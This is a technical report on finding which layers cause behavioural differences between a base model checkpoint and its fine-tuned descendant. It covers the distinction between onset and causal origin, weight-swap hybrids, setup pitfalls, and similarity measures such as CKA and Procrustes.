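# Onset and causal origin: finding which layers make two checkpoints of a neural network differ

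## What onset and causal origin mean

Developers usually train a language model in stages, first on a very large body of text and then on more specific material, such as example conversations or text from a single field. Each saved copy of the network is a checkpoint. When two checkpoints come from the same line of training, the earlier one is the base and the later one is its descendant. They share an architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so if they behave differently on the same input, some of the changed weights must be responsible. A large model has billions of weights spread over several dozen layers, and anyone who wants to understand or undo the change will want to know which layers to look at.

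The onset of a difference between two checkpoints is the first layer at which their internal states differ when both are run on the same text. The causal origin is the set of layers whose changes cause the new behaviour, which an investigator can find by exchanging weights between the checkpoints. The onset and the causal origin are often different layers.

For example, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open 32-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a descendant produced by supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock asked both whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false (Bokaro is in India, so this one is true). The base answered "False" to nearly everything, which could hide an ability to tell true statements from false ones. Laubrock therefore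 scored the models on whether they leaned further towards "True" for the true statements than for the false ones. A score of 0 is chance, a negative score means that the model ranks the statements the wrong way round, and 4.54 is the highest score that the 748 pairs of statements allow. The base scored 0.80 and the descendant 3.36. Without the negation ("The city of Bokaro is in India"), both scored at or near the ceiling. So fine-tuning changed how the model handles negation, and the question is which layers are responsible.

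### Layers, activations and weights

A language model of this kind, a transformer, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token position. Every layer computes an update to these vectors and adds it on. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) puts the whole stack into one recurrence, which in slightly different letters is

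hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the state after layer l and fₗ is whatever that layer computes. The running vector is the residual stream. The function fₗ has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, the state at layer 20 is the sum of the input and twenty updates, and each of those updates depended on the ones before.

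After the last layer the model normalises the state at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it in fuller notation,

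p(next token) = softmax(W · Norm(h))

with h the last state and W the matrix. In the negation example the answer is simply the difference between the log probabilities of "True" and "False" at this point.

The states h are activations, which are computed anew for every prompt, whereas the weights inside fₗ stay the same. Training changes the weights, and activations differ between two checkpoints only as a result. This difference can appear far from the changed weights, because a layer whose weights never changed will still produce a different output if it receives a different input. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the parts of a layer: a component can look decisive in the activations because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier in the network, even though its own weights do not implement the ability in question.

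*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with its mathematical counterpart. It ranks the channels, the single coordinates within a layer, by how much their activations differ and separately by how much their weights differ. Only 3.8 to 5.6 per cent of the channels in the top 1 per cent of one ranking are also in the top 1 per cent of the other. That is more than chance would give (about 1 per cent at most), but selecting channels by their activation differences would still miss most of those with the largest weight changes. This doesn't show that the activations pick out the wrong channels, because the largest weight changes need not be the ones that matter.

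### Deviation, readout and onset

A deviation is a difference between base and descendant on the same inputs, with a stated account of what is being compared and how large a difference counts. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) define a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen metric that exceeds a chosen threshold. In their test, they fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and measured how often it told users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help. Before fine-tuning, the model did so for 29 per cent of 93 such prompts. Afterwards, the rate fell by more than their threshold of ten percentage points.

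Inside the network the metric has to apply to activations, and a metric that does so is a readout. It may be a plain distance between the two checkpoints' states. It may be a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property (the truth of a statement, for example) from the state at a given layer. Or it may be a projection of the state onto the vocabulary, as if the layer in question were the last. Given a readout, write M(l) for the size of the difference that it registers at layer l, and τ(l) for the threshold at that layer. In the simplest case the onset is then

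onset = the smallest l for which M(l) > τ(l)

and investigators often add a demand that the difference persist for several layers.

This definition depends on a readout, a threshold and, through M, a set of inputs, but not on a cause. Changing the readout, the threshold or the inputs can move the onset or make it disappear.

Two reasonable probes for truth can disagree about whether two checkpoints differ at a given depth, even on the same statements. Laubrock trained a probe on the negated statements within each OLMo 2 checkpoint, using the state at the final position two thirds of the way up the network. It separated true from false perfectly in both the base and its fine-tuned descendant, so by this readout the two do not differ at this depth, although their answers do. Laubrock also trained a probe on the affirmative statements within each checkpoint and applied it to the negated ones.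 In the base it got true and false the wrong way round (a score of −1.28), apparently because it detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". In the descendant it got them the right way round, though not very well (+0.69).

An investigator who had tested only affirmative statements would have seen both models score near the maximum, with no deviation in their answers to explain.

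The decision rule can distort the estimated onset just as much. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) planted a weak signal at stage 20 of a synthetic stack of 65 stages. The noise was correlated between neighbouring stages, as it tends to be in a transformer. A rule that required three consecutive stages above the threshold put the onset at stage 1, while one that required five correctly put it at stage 20. They studied when a signal becomes detectable within one model, not how two checkpoints differ, but the onset of a deviation depends on the same sort of rule.

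A complete onset claim is therefore rather long-winded: by this readout, at this threshold, on these prompts, the checkpoints first differ at layer 12. Short versions are harmless as long as everyone remembers the rest. (The word has a rival use as well. Ciaperoni and colleagues mean by "onset localization" the search for the moment in training at which a change first appears. Onset in the sense defined above is a matter of depth in the network.)

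### Causal origin, necessity and sufficiency

A claim about causal origin is instead about what would have happened if particular weights had not changed. If layers 9 to 16 are the origin of the new behaviour, then a model with the base's weights in those layers and the descendant's weights everywhere else would not show that behaviour. Training did not produce such a model, so running the two checkpoints as they are does not show how it would behave. But the checkpoints have the same architecture, so an investigator can combine their layers to build the model and run it.

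Laubrock built hybrids of roughly this sort and tested them on a subset of 300 statement pairs. On these pairs, the OLMo 2 base scored 0.63 and its descendant scored 3.20. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base and the rest from the descendant scored 3.76, so the fine-tuned changes in those 8 layers were not needed for the improvement. With the first 16 layers from the base, the score dropped to 0.38, so the improvement depended on something in layers 9 to 16, regardless of what the activations look like in other layers.

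A set of weight changes is *necessary* for the deviation if undoing only those changes makes the deviation disappear. The test is to restore the base's weights in those layers of the descendant.

The weight changes in a set of layers are *sufficient* for the deviation if they produce it without any of the other changes. The test is to copy the descendant's weights for those layers into the base and check whether the deviation appears.

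The OLMo 2 hybrids just described test necessity. Laubrock found a clear case of sufficiency in Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model that has the same trouble with negation. Its base checkpoint scored about −0.87. Replacing the base's first 12 layers with those of the fine-tuned checkpoint raised the score to 4.15, which is the full improvement from fine-tuning.

The two tests agree in easy cases, but they can disagree when training has installed the same behaviour in two separate groups of layers. Either group is then sufficient and neither is necessary, so someone who only restores base weights, one group at a time, will wrongly conclude that neither group produces the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists this kind of redundancy among the things that complicate interventions on activations, and recommends combining tests that restore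 a behaviour with tests that destroy it. In the opposite case, changes to some layers work only when other layers have changed too. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) replaced roughly the last 40 per cent of the layers in base models with those of their instruction-tuned descendants. Over five pairs of models, this shifted the preference for the descendant's next token over the base's by 0.76 logits on average. The same swap shifted it by 2.44 logits when the earlier layers already came from the descendant, so much of the effect of the late changes depended on the early ones.

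For this reason, the causal origin is generally a set of layers, and layers may belong to it to different degrees. The degree is usually measured by recovery, which is the share of the gap between base and descendant that an intervention reproduces or removes. Restoring layers after training is also not quite equivalent to never having changed them. If layers 9 to 16 had been frozen during training, other layers might have learned to perform the same function, and testing a hybrid assembled afterwards cannot reveal whether they would have.

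### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Which layer is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. *Where is the deviation visible?* A readout answers this, and the onset is the first such place. Being visible does not amount to being used: the OLMo 2 base held the truth of every negated statement in a form that a probe could extract, and its answers made little use of it.

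2. *Where do activations carry it?* To find out, one replaces activations in one checkpoint with those of the other and watches whether the answer follows. In the OLMo 2 pair the place moves along the prompt as depth increases. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, Laubrock found that the descendant's states at the words of the statement transferred 82 per cent of the improvement to the base at layer 12. By layer 16 the states after the statement transferred 97 per cent, and the final position alone did the work only from layer 20 onward. Laubrock is careful to add that such a swap shows where the difference sits at a layer and not which computation put it there.

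3. *Which changed weights produce it?* This is the question of causal origin, and exchanging weights is the direct way to answer it. For OLMo 2 the answer was layers 9 to 16, so an investigator who watched the final position alone would have arrived at least four layers late.

4. *Which training data, or which steps of training, caused those weights to change?* Swaps between two finished checkpoints cannot settle this.

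A different kind of evidence links a change to the training data. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base several times on the same 20,000 conversations and varied only about 2,000 added examples, in which the model had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The score on new examples was 4.28 with correct labels and 0.13 with random labels. This is good evidence that the added examples caused the difference, but it does not show which layers they changed. The evidence for negation is only suggestive. The fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, which is consistent with the improvement but does not prove that they caused it. Tracing a change to its training data is a separate subject that this report does not cover.

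### What goes wrong in practice

An engineer who finds an unwelcome deviation can use a layer number to repair that layer, freeze it in the next round of training, or monitor it. If the number is an onset, repairing or freezing the layer may leave the cause in place. In the medical case, Ciaperoni and colleagues compared the model before and after its bad training and found the largest divergence at the third layer from the end. When they put the earlier model's state at that layer into the later one, recommendations of urgent care rose by 11.8 percentage points, a partial recovery. Retraining the third-to-last layer might still miss the cause, because the swapped-in state contains what all the layers below had added to the stream. We would expect the same result if the harmful weight changes were much lower down, and Ciaperoni and colleagues do not claim to have ruled that out.

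The onset may be enough for monitoring, which only has to detect that the checkpoints differ, as long as the monitored prompts resemble the ones used to find the onset.

Intervening where a difference is most conspicuous can also fail. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traces how post-training changes the way models in two families, Tulu and OLMo, respond to cues in the prompt. Certain attention heads, the "readers", attend to the cue, but most of the difference between training stages transferred through the six layers directly below the lowest reader. Adjusting attention at the readers, an obvious place to intervene, moved part of the difference in OLMo, but in Tulu it moved none of the behaviour in the intended direction.

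## Preparing a fair comparison between two checkpoints

Two checkpoints can appear to differ at some layer for reasons unrelated to training. They may have received different tokens or run at different numerical precisions, or one may have loaded with some of its weights missing. These faults may not cause an error message, and any of them can produce a smooth, believable curve across the layers.

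### A number for the deviation

The work starts with a number that the investigator can compute for both checkpoints on the same prompt. Where a prompt x has two competing answers, A and B, a convenient choice is the difference between their log probabilities:

m(x) = log p(A | x) − log p(B | x)

The deviation is then the average of m for the descendant minus the average of m for the base. Laubrock's negation score is built from such differences. A rate measured on whole written answers, such as the share of medical replies that urge immediate care, can show that behaviour has changed. It is hard to use inside the network, because the advice is spread over many token positions. The investigator then needs a second measure, taken at one position after a fixed text, and should check that it rises and falls with the rate.

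It is best to settle the number and the prompts before looking at any layer, partly because every later intervention gets divided by the gap:

recovery = (m after the intervention − m of the base) / (m of the descendant − m of the base)

If the gap on some prompt is only 0.1 and numerical noise moves the score by 0.05, noise alone can look like 50 per cent recovery. Averaging the numerator and the denominator separately over all prompts before dividing avoids most of this error. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, computed a similar ratio for each query when swapping between two runs of one model. On one class of questions, the mean for Mistral 7B was 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Small gaps on some queries are one possible explanation for this wide spread.

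### The same tokens for both

Letting each checkpoint generate its own answer spoils a layer-by-layer comparison, because the two networks then process different words. Suppose both receive the same question, and the base begins its answer with "It" while the descendant begins with "You". Their vectors at that position already differ at layer 0, the embedding step that turns tokens into vectors before any transformer layer runs. Two runs of a *single* checkpoint on these two texts would also differ there, so the difference isn't evidence that the weights differ. Later positions are affected too, even where both answers use the same word, because attention brings in information from the earlier words that differ.

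A fair comparison requires choosing the text first and feeding it to both checkpoints. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the comparison is valid at every position in the shared prefix. In some experiments, the prefix ends where the checkpoints' most likely next tokens first differ. The text can come from either checkpoint or from a third source, but text generated by one checkpoint may be very unlikely under the other. Repeating the comparison with text from each checkpoint shows whether the result depends on the source.

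When both checkpoints receive identical tokens, their layer 0 states can differ only if training changed the embedding table. This provides a way to check the setup without extra work. If the two files contain the same table but the layer 0 states differ, something went wrong with the inputs.

Chat templates are a common source of unfair comparisons. A descendant trained on conversations has usually learned a format with markers around the user's words to show who is speaking, whereas a base model usually has no such format. Giving each checkpoint its usual format therefore gives them different inputs. It is safer to produce one list of token numbers, confirm that both tokenizers agree on it, and pass that list to both models. The shared format still isn't neutral, since plain text is unusual for the descendant and the base may have learned little about the markers. We would run the comparison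 in both formats and treat a deviation that appears in only one as partly a response to the format.

TransformerLens is a software library for inspecting the insides of language models. Its guide *Debugging Numerical Divergence* attributes most failures of text quality to settings such as the start-of-text token, the padding side, the end-of-text token and the template. The guide warns against copying these settings from a sibling model, because they belong to the individual model and not to the architecture. The warning also applies to a base model and its descendant.

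Marín lost one of seven models to a tokenization problem. The tokenizer of Qwen2 1.5B split several of the answers into pieces, so the measurement at the last position came from the middle of an answer. The preference between right and wrong answers then stayed at chance level, 0.50, at every layer. A model too small to process the facts could easily produce the same result, and Marín leaves open whether Qwen2 1.5B is too small.

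A fair comparison also requires knowing exactly which files were used. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found that a package they used for protein data served a 2024 release instead of the 2026 one, without a warning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the provider of a model behind a web service may similarly put a new checkpoint behind an old name. Recording a checksum for the prompts and each weight file takes a minute and makes it possible to check whether two runs used the same files.

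### Precision, batches and the noise floor

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers slightly affects the total. A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order when the size of the batch (the group of prompts it processes together) changes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits in batches of different sizes. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a sentence that a model completes with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

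This happens even under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs varied because rounding can change which token ranks first, after which the texts diverge. Using 32-bit numbers (fp32) instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced the variation. Software fixes for lower precision exist, but *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that its fix narrows the gap between precisions without guaranteeing identical outputs.

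Both checkpoints should run at the same precision, preferably fp32, on the same type of GPU, with the same prompts in each batch and the same padding. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Converting the activations to fp32 after a 16-bit run does not restore the digits lost during the run.

TransformerLens gives a feel for the sizes involved. These are the largest differences that its developers usually see between two correct implementations of one model:

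| Number format and attention code | Largest difference from rounding |
|---|---|
| fp32, plain ("eager") attention | below 0.00005 |
| fp32, PyTorch's built-in fast attention | below 0.0005 |
| bf16 (a 16-bit format), plain attention | below 0.01 |

The guide also has an easy test for doubtful cases, which is to repeat the run with 64-bit numbers. A difference caused by rounding noise shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug or by changed weights stays about the same size.

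Investigators have to measure the noise floor for each comparison themselves. An easy way is to run the base checkpoint twice on the chosen prompts and record the difference at every layer. The two runs should differ in whatever the real comparison cannot hold fixed, such as the batch or the machine. If everything is fixed, the runs may agree to the last bit, and a floor of zero would be misleading for checkpoints that ran on different GPUs.

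For a fine-tuned pair, though, even an honest floor of this kind is usually much too low. Any further training changes the weights, so a descendant will clear it at nearly every layer regardless of what it learned. The more useful measurement needs a control fine-tune: train the base again with the same settings and for the same number of steps, on similar data without the material under study. For a model that learned from bad medical advice, the control could be the same base trained on sound medical advice of equal length. If both end up equally far from the base at layer 20, then that distance is not evidence of anything particular to the bad advice. (They may have moved in different directions, which a plain distance would miss.)

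Laubrock's runs with correct and random labels have this design, although Laubrock compared their behaviour, not their layers. A single control doesn't show how much controls vary, so it is worth training several with different random seeds if the budget allows. The threshold τ(l) has to account for their spread at each layer.

### When the first mismatch does locate the fault

When two implementations of a network should compute the same function but one has a bug, engineers often find the fault by looking for the first layer at which the two disagree.

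TransformerLens regularly requires this kind of comparison because it connects its own measuring points to HuggingFace models, and the two versions should give the same output. When they don't, the guide recommends starting with a single token in fp32 and comparing the embedding, then the attention output, the feed-forward output and the state after each layer in turn. The first disagreement shows where to look. If the embeddings differ, the likely cause is a missing scale factor. If the inputs to attention match but its output doesn't, the code has probably split the attention heads incorrectly.

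*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training runs. In one case, a gradient alarm went off more than 3,000 steps into a run on a thousand GPUs, and experts spent five days investigating without progress. The cause was a timing error in the embedding table's update code that occasionally corrupted a few of the table's entries. At the first affected step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001, too little to notice on a chart.

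OpGuard records a short fingerprint of the tensors (arrays of numbers) entering and leaving each operation in a suspect run and a reference run. It then finds the longest stretch over which the two runs agree bit for bit, and debugging starts at the first mismatch after that. Zhou and colleagues require exact equality because no single tolerance works everywhere. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but serious in a normalisation constant. They report that the system helped diagnose 20 production bugs at ByteDance.

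Both runs must start from equivalent checkpoints, read the same data in the same order, draw the same random numbers and use the same numerical rules. Then, if an operation's inputs match but its outputs do not, the fault must be in that operation. Zhou and colleagues state that a mismatch can also reflect an intentional change in the computation. In that case, engineers can use the matching stretch only to see how far the two runs behave alike.

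Ordinary fine-tuning intentionally adjusts the weights of every layer, so the first mismatch appears at the embedding or the first layer, whether the descendant learned medicine or French. An engineer who corrects the first faulty operation in a run can expect the later mismatches to disappear, but resetting layer 1 of a 32-layer descendant leaves 31 changed layers. Allowing a tolerance doesn't solve this problem, because the location of the first mismatch then depends on the tolerance as well as the weights.

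Exact comparison is still useful for checking the setup when training has left the early layers unchanged. If training updated only layers 17 to 32 and left the embedding table unchanged, the outputs of the first 16 layers must match bit for bit under controlled conditions. A mismatch in those layers points to a mistake in the setup. A mismatch at layer 17 only confirms that training changed that layer, and a later layer could still be responsible for the difference in behaviour.

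### Two failures without an error message

The Boltz-2 model predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues wanted to study it layer by layer but found that the public checkpoint lacks 128 parameters that the public code expects. These belong to a normalisation step in the attention module of each of the 64 blocks. There are two per block, presumably a scale and a shift, so each would be an array rather than a single number. The researchers report that the missing parameters get random starting values and that the model runs normally, but every state read from it is partly noise. They found no public version of the code that fits the checkpoint, so they used the older Boltz-1 instead. Their report is the only evidence of the problem so far.

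If an investigator loaded one checkpoint in this condition and the other intact, a deviation could appear from the first block onwards. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem, because the values stay the same once the model is in memory. Loading the model twice would reveal random values, but not fixed ones. PyTorch, the library most researchers use, by default starts this kind of normalisation at a scale of one and a shift of zero, so loading twice would not reveal the problem there.

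The check that works is to compare the parameter names in the file with those the code expects. PyTorch does this by default and, if any names are missing, stops with an error that lists them, as in the forum thread *Missing keys in load_state_dict*. With strict=False, it continues and returns lists of the missing and unexpected names. In another thread, *Load_state_dict with strict=False returns IncompatibleKeys tuple*, a user mistook the returned object for an error when loading had succeeded. Ignoring the object when it does list missing names is a more serious mistake. Both lists should be empty for both checkpoints.

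The StableLM-2 failure arose in the patching itself. Marín gave a model the same question twice, followed once by the right answer and once by a wrong one, and copied the state at one layer from the first run into the second. Marín then measured how much of the right answer's logit this restored. The average was close to zero at most depths in LLaMA-2 13B, but in StableLM-2 1.6B it was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and 1.38 on one class of questions. Marín concluded that the saved states did not match the layers receiving them because the StableLM-2 code stores its layers under a different name, and that every layer therefore received a state from near the end of the computation. Marín excluded the model and wrote a correction but has not yet rerun the experiment, so the diagnosis is plausible but untested.

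Marín treats recovery above 1 as impossible, which is too strict. Laubrock's OLMo 2 hybrid with 8 base layers outscored the descendant, giving a recovery of 1.22. Full recovery at the first layer can also be valid. Marín's two runs differ only in their last token, so replacing the whole state at that position is equivalent to replacing the token and should give a recovery of exactly 1 at any layer. That would not explain StableLM-2's recovery of 1.38 or its standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9, so something was probably wrong with that model. But by the same reasoning, the values near zero that Marín accepts for LLaMA-2 13B also need an explanation.

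A more dependable check is to copy a run's state back into the same run at the same layer. The logits should not change by more than the noise floor. If the layer numbers are misaligned, they will, but the top answer may well stay the same, so one has to compare the logits themselves. This mistake is easy to make because entry 0 in HuggingFace's list of states is the embedding, so the output of block 5 is entry 6. Marín's correction saves and inserts the state at the same point in the code, which keeps the layers aligned for any architecture. Marín also found that the patching code could conflict with the library's own code for collecting states and silently fill the output with invalid numbers, so it is worth testing for those too.

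Layer 0 provides a further check on a comparison between two checkpoints. If the checkpoints share an embedding table and read the same tokens, copying the descendant's layer 0 state into the base changes nothing, so recovery must be zero.

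## Measuring the deviation at each layer

Running both checkpoints on the same tokens gives two matrices at each layer, X for the base and Y for the descendant, with a row for each token position and a column for each coordinate of the residual stream. A readout reduces the two matrices to a single number, and computing it at every layer gives a profile of the deviation over depth. Readouts differ mainly in which information they discard, and all of them discard most of what the matrices contain.

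### Comparing matching states

The most direct readout is the relative difference norm:

r = ‖Y − X‖ / ‖X‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The division is needed because states in the residual stream usually grow longer with depth, so the raw distance would tend to rise anyway. The norm is zero only if every state is identical, which makes it the right choice for checking a setup and a sensible first look at any pair. But it treats all directions alike, so a change that no later layer reads counts as much as one that reverses the answer.

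Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two matching states x and y:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' states is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Investigators usually average it over positions. It ignores the states' lengths, which is often reasonable because most transformers normalise a state before passing it to attention or the feed-forward network. Length still has some effect, since the next layer's update changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

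Two states with a high cosine can still differ in a way that strongly affects the output. Suppose the base's state is (10, 0) and the descendant's is (10, 1). Their cosine is 0.995 and their relative difference norm is 0.1. If a later readout ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 5, its result moves from 0 to 5. If that result is the difference between two answers' logits, the odds between them change by a factor of about 150. Normalisation would shrink these numbers in a real model, but the readout could also have larger weights. Fine-tuning is quite likely to produce small changes in directions that strongly affect the output, because it adjusts weights according to their effect on the output.

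Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured a cosine profile for two models that control robots, OpenVLA and its fine-tuned counterpart OpenVLA-OFT. Both are built on the 32-layer language model Llama 2. OpenVLA outputs each movement as a series of discrete tokens, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous values. The researchers showed both models the same images, 50 from each of four sets of simulated tasks, and compared the models' mean activations at every layer.

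| Layer, counted from 0 | Cosine similarity of mean activations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | 0.997, falling to 0.980 |
| 31 (the last) | 0.917–0.938 |

OFT models trained on different sets of tasks differed less from one another at layer 31 (0.973–0.992). Grant and colleagues therefore attribute the divergence in the late layers more to the new output format than to the choice of tasks. They conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the network and leaves the early and middle layers intact.

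These figures don't justify the word "intact". With a cosine of 0.999, two states can still have a perpendicular difference of about 4.5 per cent of a state's length. The researchers also averaged the activations before comparing them, so differences that point in opposite directions for different images would have cancelled out.

The first row of the table is also a reason for caution. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower value at layer 0 to different input embeddings. Each layer adds to the stream, so that difference should persist at layer 1 unless the layer's update happens to cancel it. More likely, layer 1 adds a large component common to both models, which makes the difference look small by comparison. That would also partly explain the high cosines in layers 1 to 15.

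The two models may also differ in more than their weights. OpenVLA generates its tokens in order, whereas OFT lets positions attend to later ones. And since the paper describes this OpenVLA as fine-tuned with discrete action tokens, both models may have been fine-tuned from a common base, rather than OFT from OpenVLA.

One can check whether a cosine is high for uninteresting reasons by computing it between the base model's states for different prompts. If unrelated prompts already give 0.98, then a cosine of 0.98 between the checkpoints on the same prompt is a large difference.

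### Allowing for a rotation

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem, comparing networks trained from different random starting weights. The seventh coordinate of one network doesn't correspond to the seventh coordinate of the other, so a direct comparison is meaningless. A useful measure has to give the same result however the coordinates are rotated.

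The orthogonal Procrustes distance achieves this by rotating or reflecting one table until it fits the other as closely as possible, and then measuring what is left:

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here R ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the last term contains the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Researchers usually first subtract each column's mean and scale both tables to length 1, so d² lies between 0 and 2. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also includes a version of cosine similarity that applies the best rotation before comparing the states.

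Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose, does not have to find the rotation. In its linear form, with the column means again subtracted, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the dot product between their rows in X times the dot product between their rows in Y. CKA is therefore high when inputs close together in one checkpoint are also close together in the other. It reaches 1 when the two sets of states differ only in rotation and overall size.

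Suppose the base has the states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four inputs, and the descendant has the same states rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The distances between the states are unchanged, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, although each state has a cosine of 0 with its counterpart. A later layer that uses the first coordinate gets 2, −2, 0 and 0 from the base but 0, 0, −1 and 1 from the descendant. Unless training has also rotated that layer's weights to match, its output will differ. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly cautions, when comparing layers within a network, that a high CKA shows similar geometry but not that one layer is a copy of another.

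A descendant inherits its base's coordinates, so there is usually no arbitrary rotation to remove, and removing one may hide the change the investigator is looking for. The direct comparisons should therefore come first. If they show a large difference, Procrustes can then measure how much of it is only a rotation. CKA is better suited to networks trained independently or with layers of different widths.

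### Published criticisms of CKA

Two groups have found opposite faults in CKA: it can overlook changes that matter and react strongly to changes that don't.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the directions along which the states vary least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components, when the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). Procrustes reached its threshold after they had deleted about 85 per cent, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent.

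CKA is not very sensitive to weak components because it depends on the fourth powers of the components' strengths. If the base's states have a strong component of size 10 and a weak one of size 1, and the descendant has lost the weak one completely, CKA falls from 1 to 0.99995, while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.0099. CKA changes very little even if the behaviour depends on the weak component.

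The figure of 97 per cent does not apply directly to a base model and its descendant, because models trained from different seeds are far apart and a control fine-tune would set a much lower threshold. The insensitivity to weak components remains at any threshold.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite fault. They started with two identical sets of states and moved some of the states in one set along a single direction. For a single outlier among n states, they proved that as the distance grows, CKA falls towards roughly

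(1/n) × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √D

where x is the outlier's original state and D is the effective number of dimensions that the states occupy. With 10,000 states, a D of 100 and an outlier of ordinary original length, the limit is 0.001. So 9,999 states can match perfectly while CKA suggests that the sets have almost nothing in common. The next layer can ignore the shift entirely if its weights are perpendicular to that direction. Davari and colleagues also report that they could push CKA up or down without much change in what a network does.

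This matters in practice for language models, because the state at the first token position often has a norm many times larger than the rest. Computing CKA with and without that position shows how much of the result depends on it.

Ding and colleagues suggest Procrustes as the alternative, and it performed more consistently in their tests. They ranked models by their distance from the most accurate one and checked whether the ranking matched the differences in performance. For 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds and tested on unfamiliar kinds of sentences, the rank correlation was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. But when the pretraining seeds varied too, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two stress tests, so the distance between states is a poor guide to behaviour in such cases.

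Anyone who still wants to use CKA needs enough data for a stable estimate. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. These were image models, so the numbers may differ for text. If the activations do not fit in memory, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes how to estimate CKA from small batches.

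Shuffling the rows of one table, so that the inputs no longer match, provides a control. Grant and colleagues found a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of another robot model, and 0.02 after shuffling. A high CKA after shuffling would probably have meant that the sample was too small.

### Looking for something in particular

All the readouts so far measure how different the states are and leave open what the difference is about. A linear probe looks for a single property by computing

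s = w·h + b

from a state h, with weights w and an offset b learned from labelled examples.

There are two ways to use a probe on a pair of checkpoints. One is to train it separately on each and compare the accuracies, which tests whether the property is available in any linear form. Rotations and other reversible linear transformations do not affect this comparison. The other is to train the probe on the base and apply it unchanged to the descendant, where its score changes by w·(y − x). The readout with weight 5 in the first example was a probe of this kind. A fixed probe is the better choice when later layers have changed little, because those layers also apply old weights to new states. Both methods require labels and cannot detect changes unrelated to the property.

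A newly trained probe can fit its training examples even when the states carry no information about the labels. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples, it can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. Training it on shuffled labels shows what accuracy to expect by chance. Similarity measures that are unaffected by reversible linear transformations have the same difficulty. Kornblith and colleagues proved that these measures cannot tell two representations apart if the states have at least as many coordinates as there are examples.

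A probe may also extract a property that the model makes little use of, as with negation in the OLMo 2 base. In the robot models, probes could identify the type of instruction with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But when one of these models was told *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

If the suspected change is in how information moves between positions, the attention patterns are worth comparing. For each position, an attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the positions it can read from. A common measure of the difference between two such distributions a and b is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

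JS(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m), with m = (a + b)/2

Here KL(a‖m) is the sum of aᵢ log(aᵢ/mᵢ) over all positions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical patterns and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. It compares only where a head attends, so it misses changes to the content the head copies from those positions and to the feed-forward network in the same layer.

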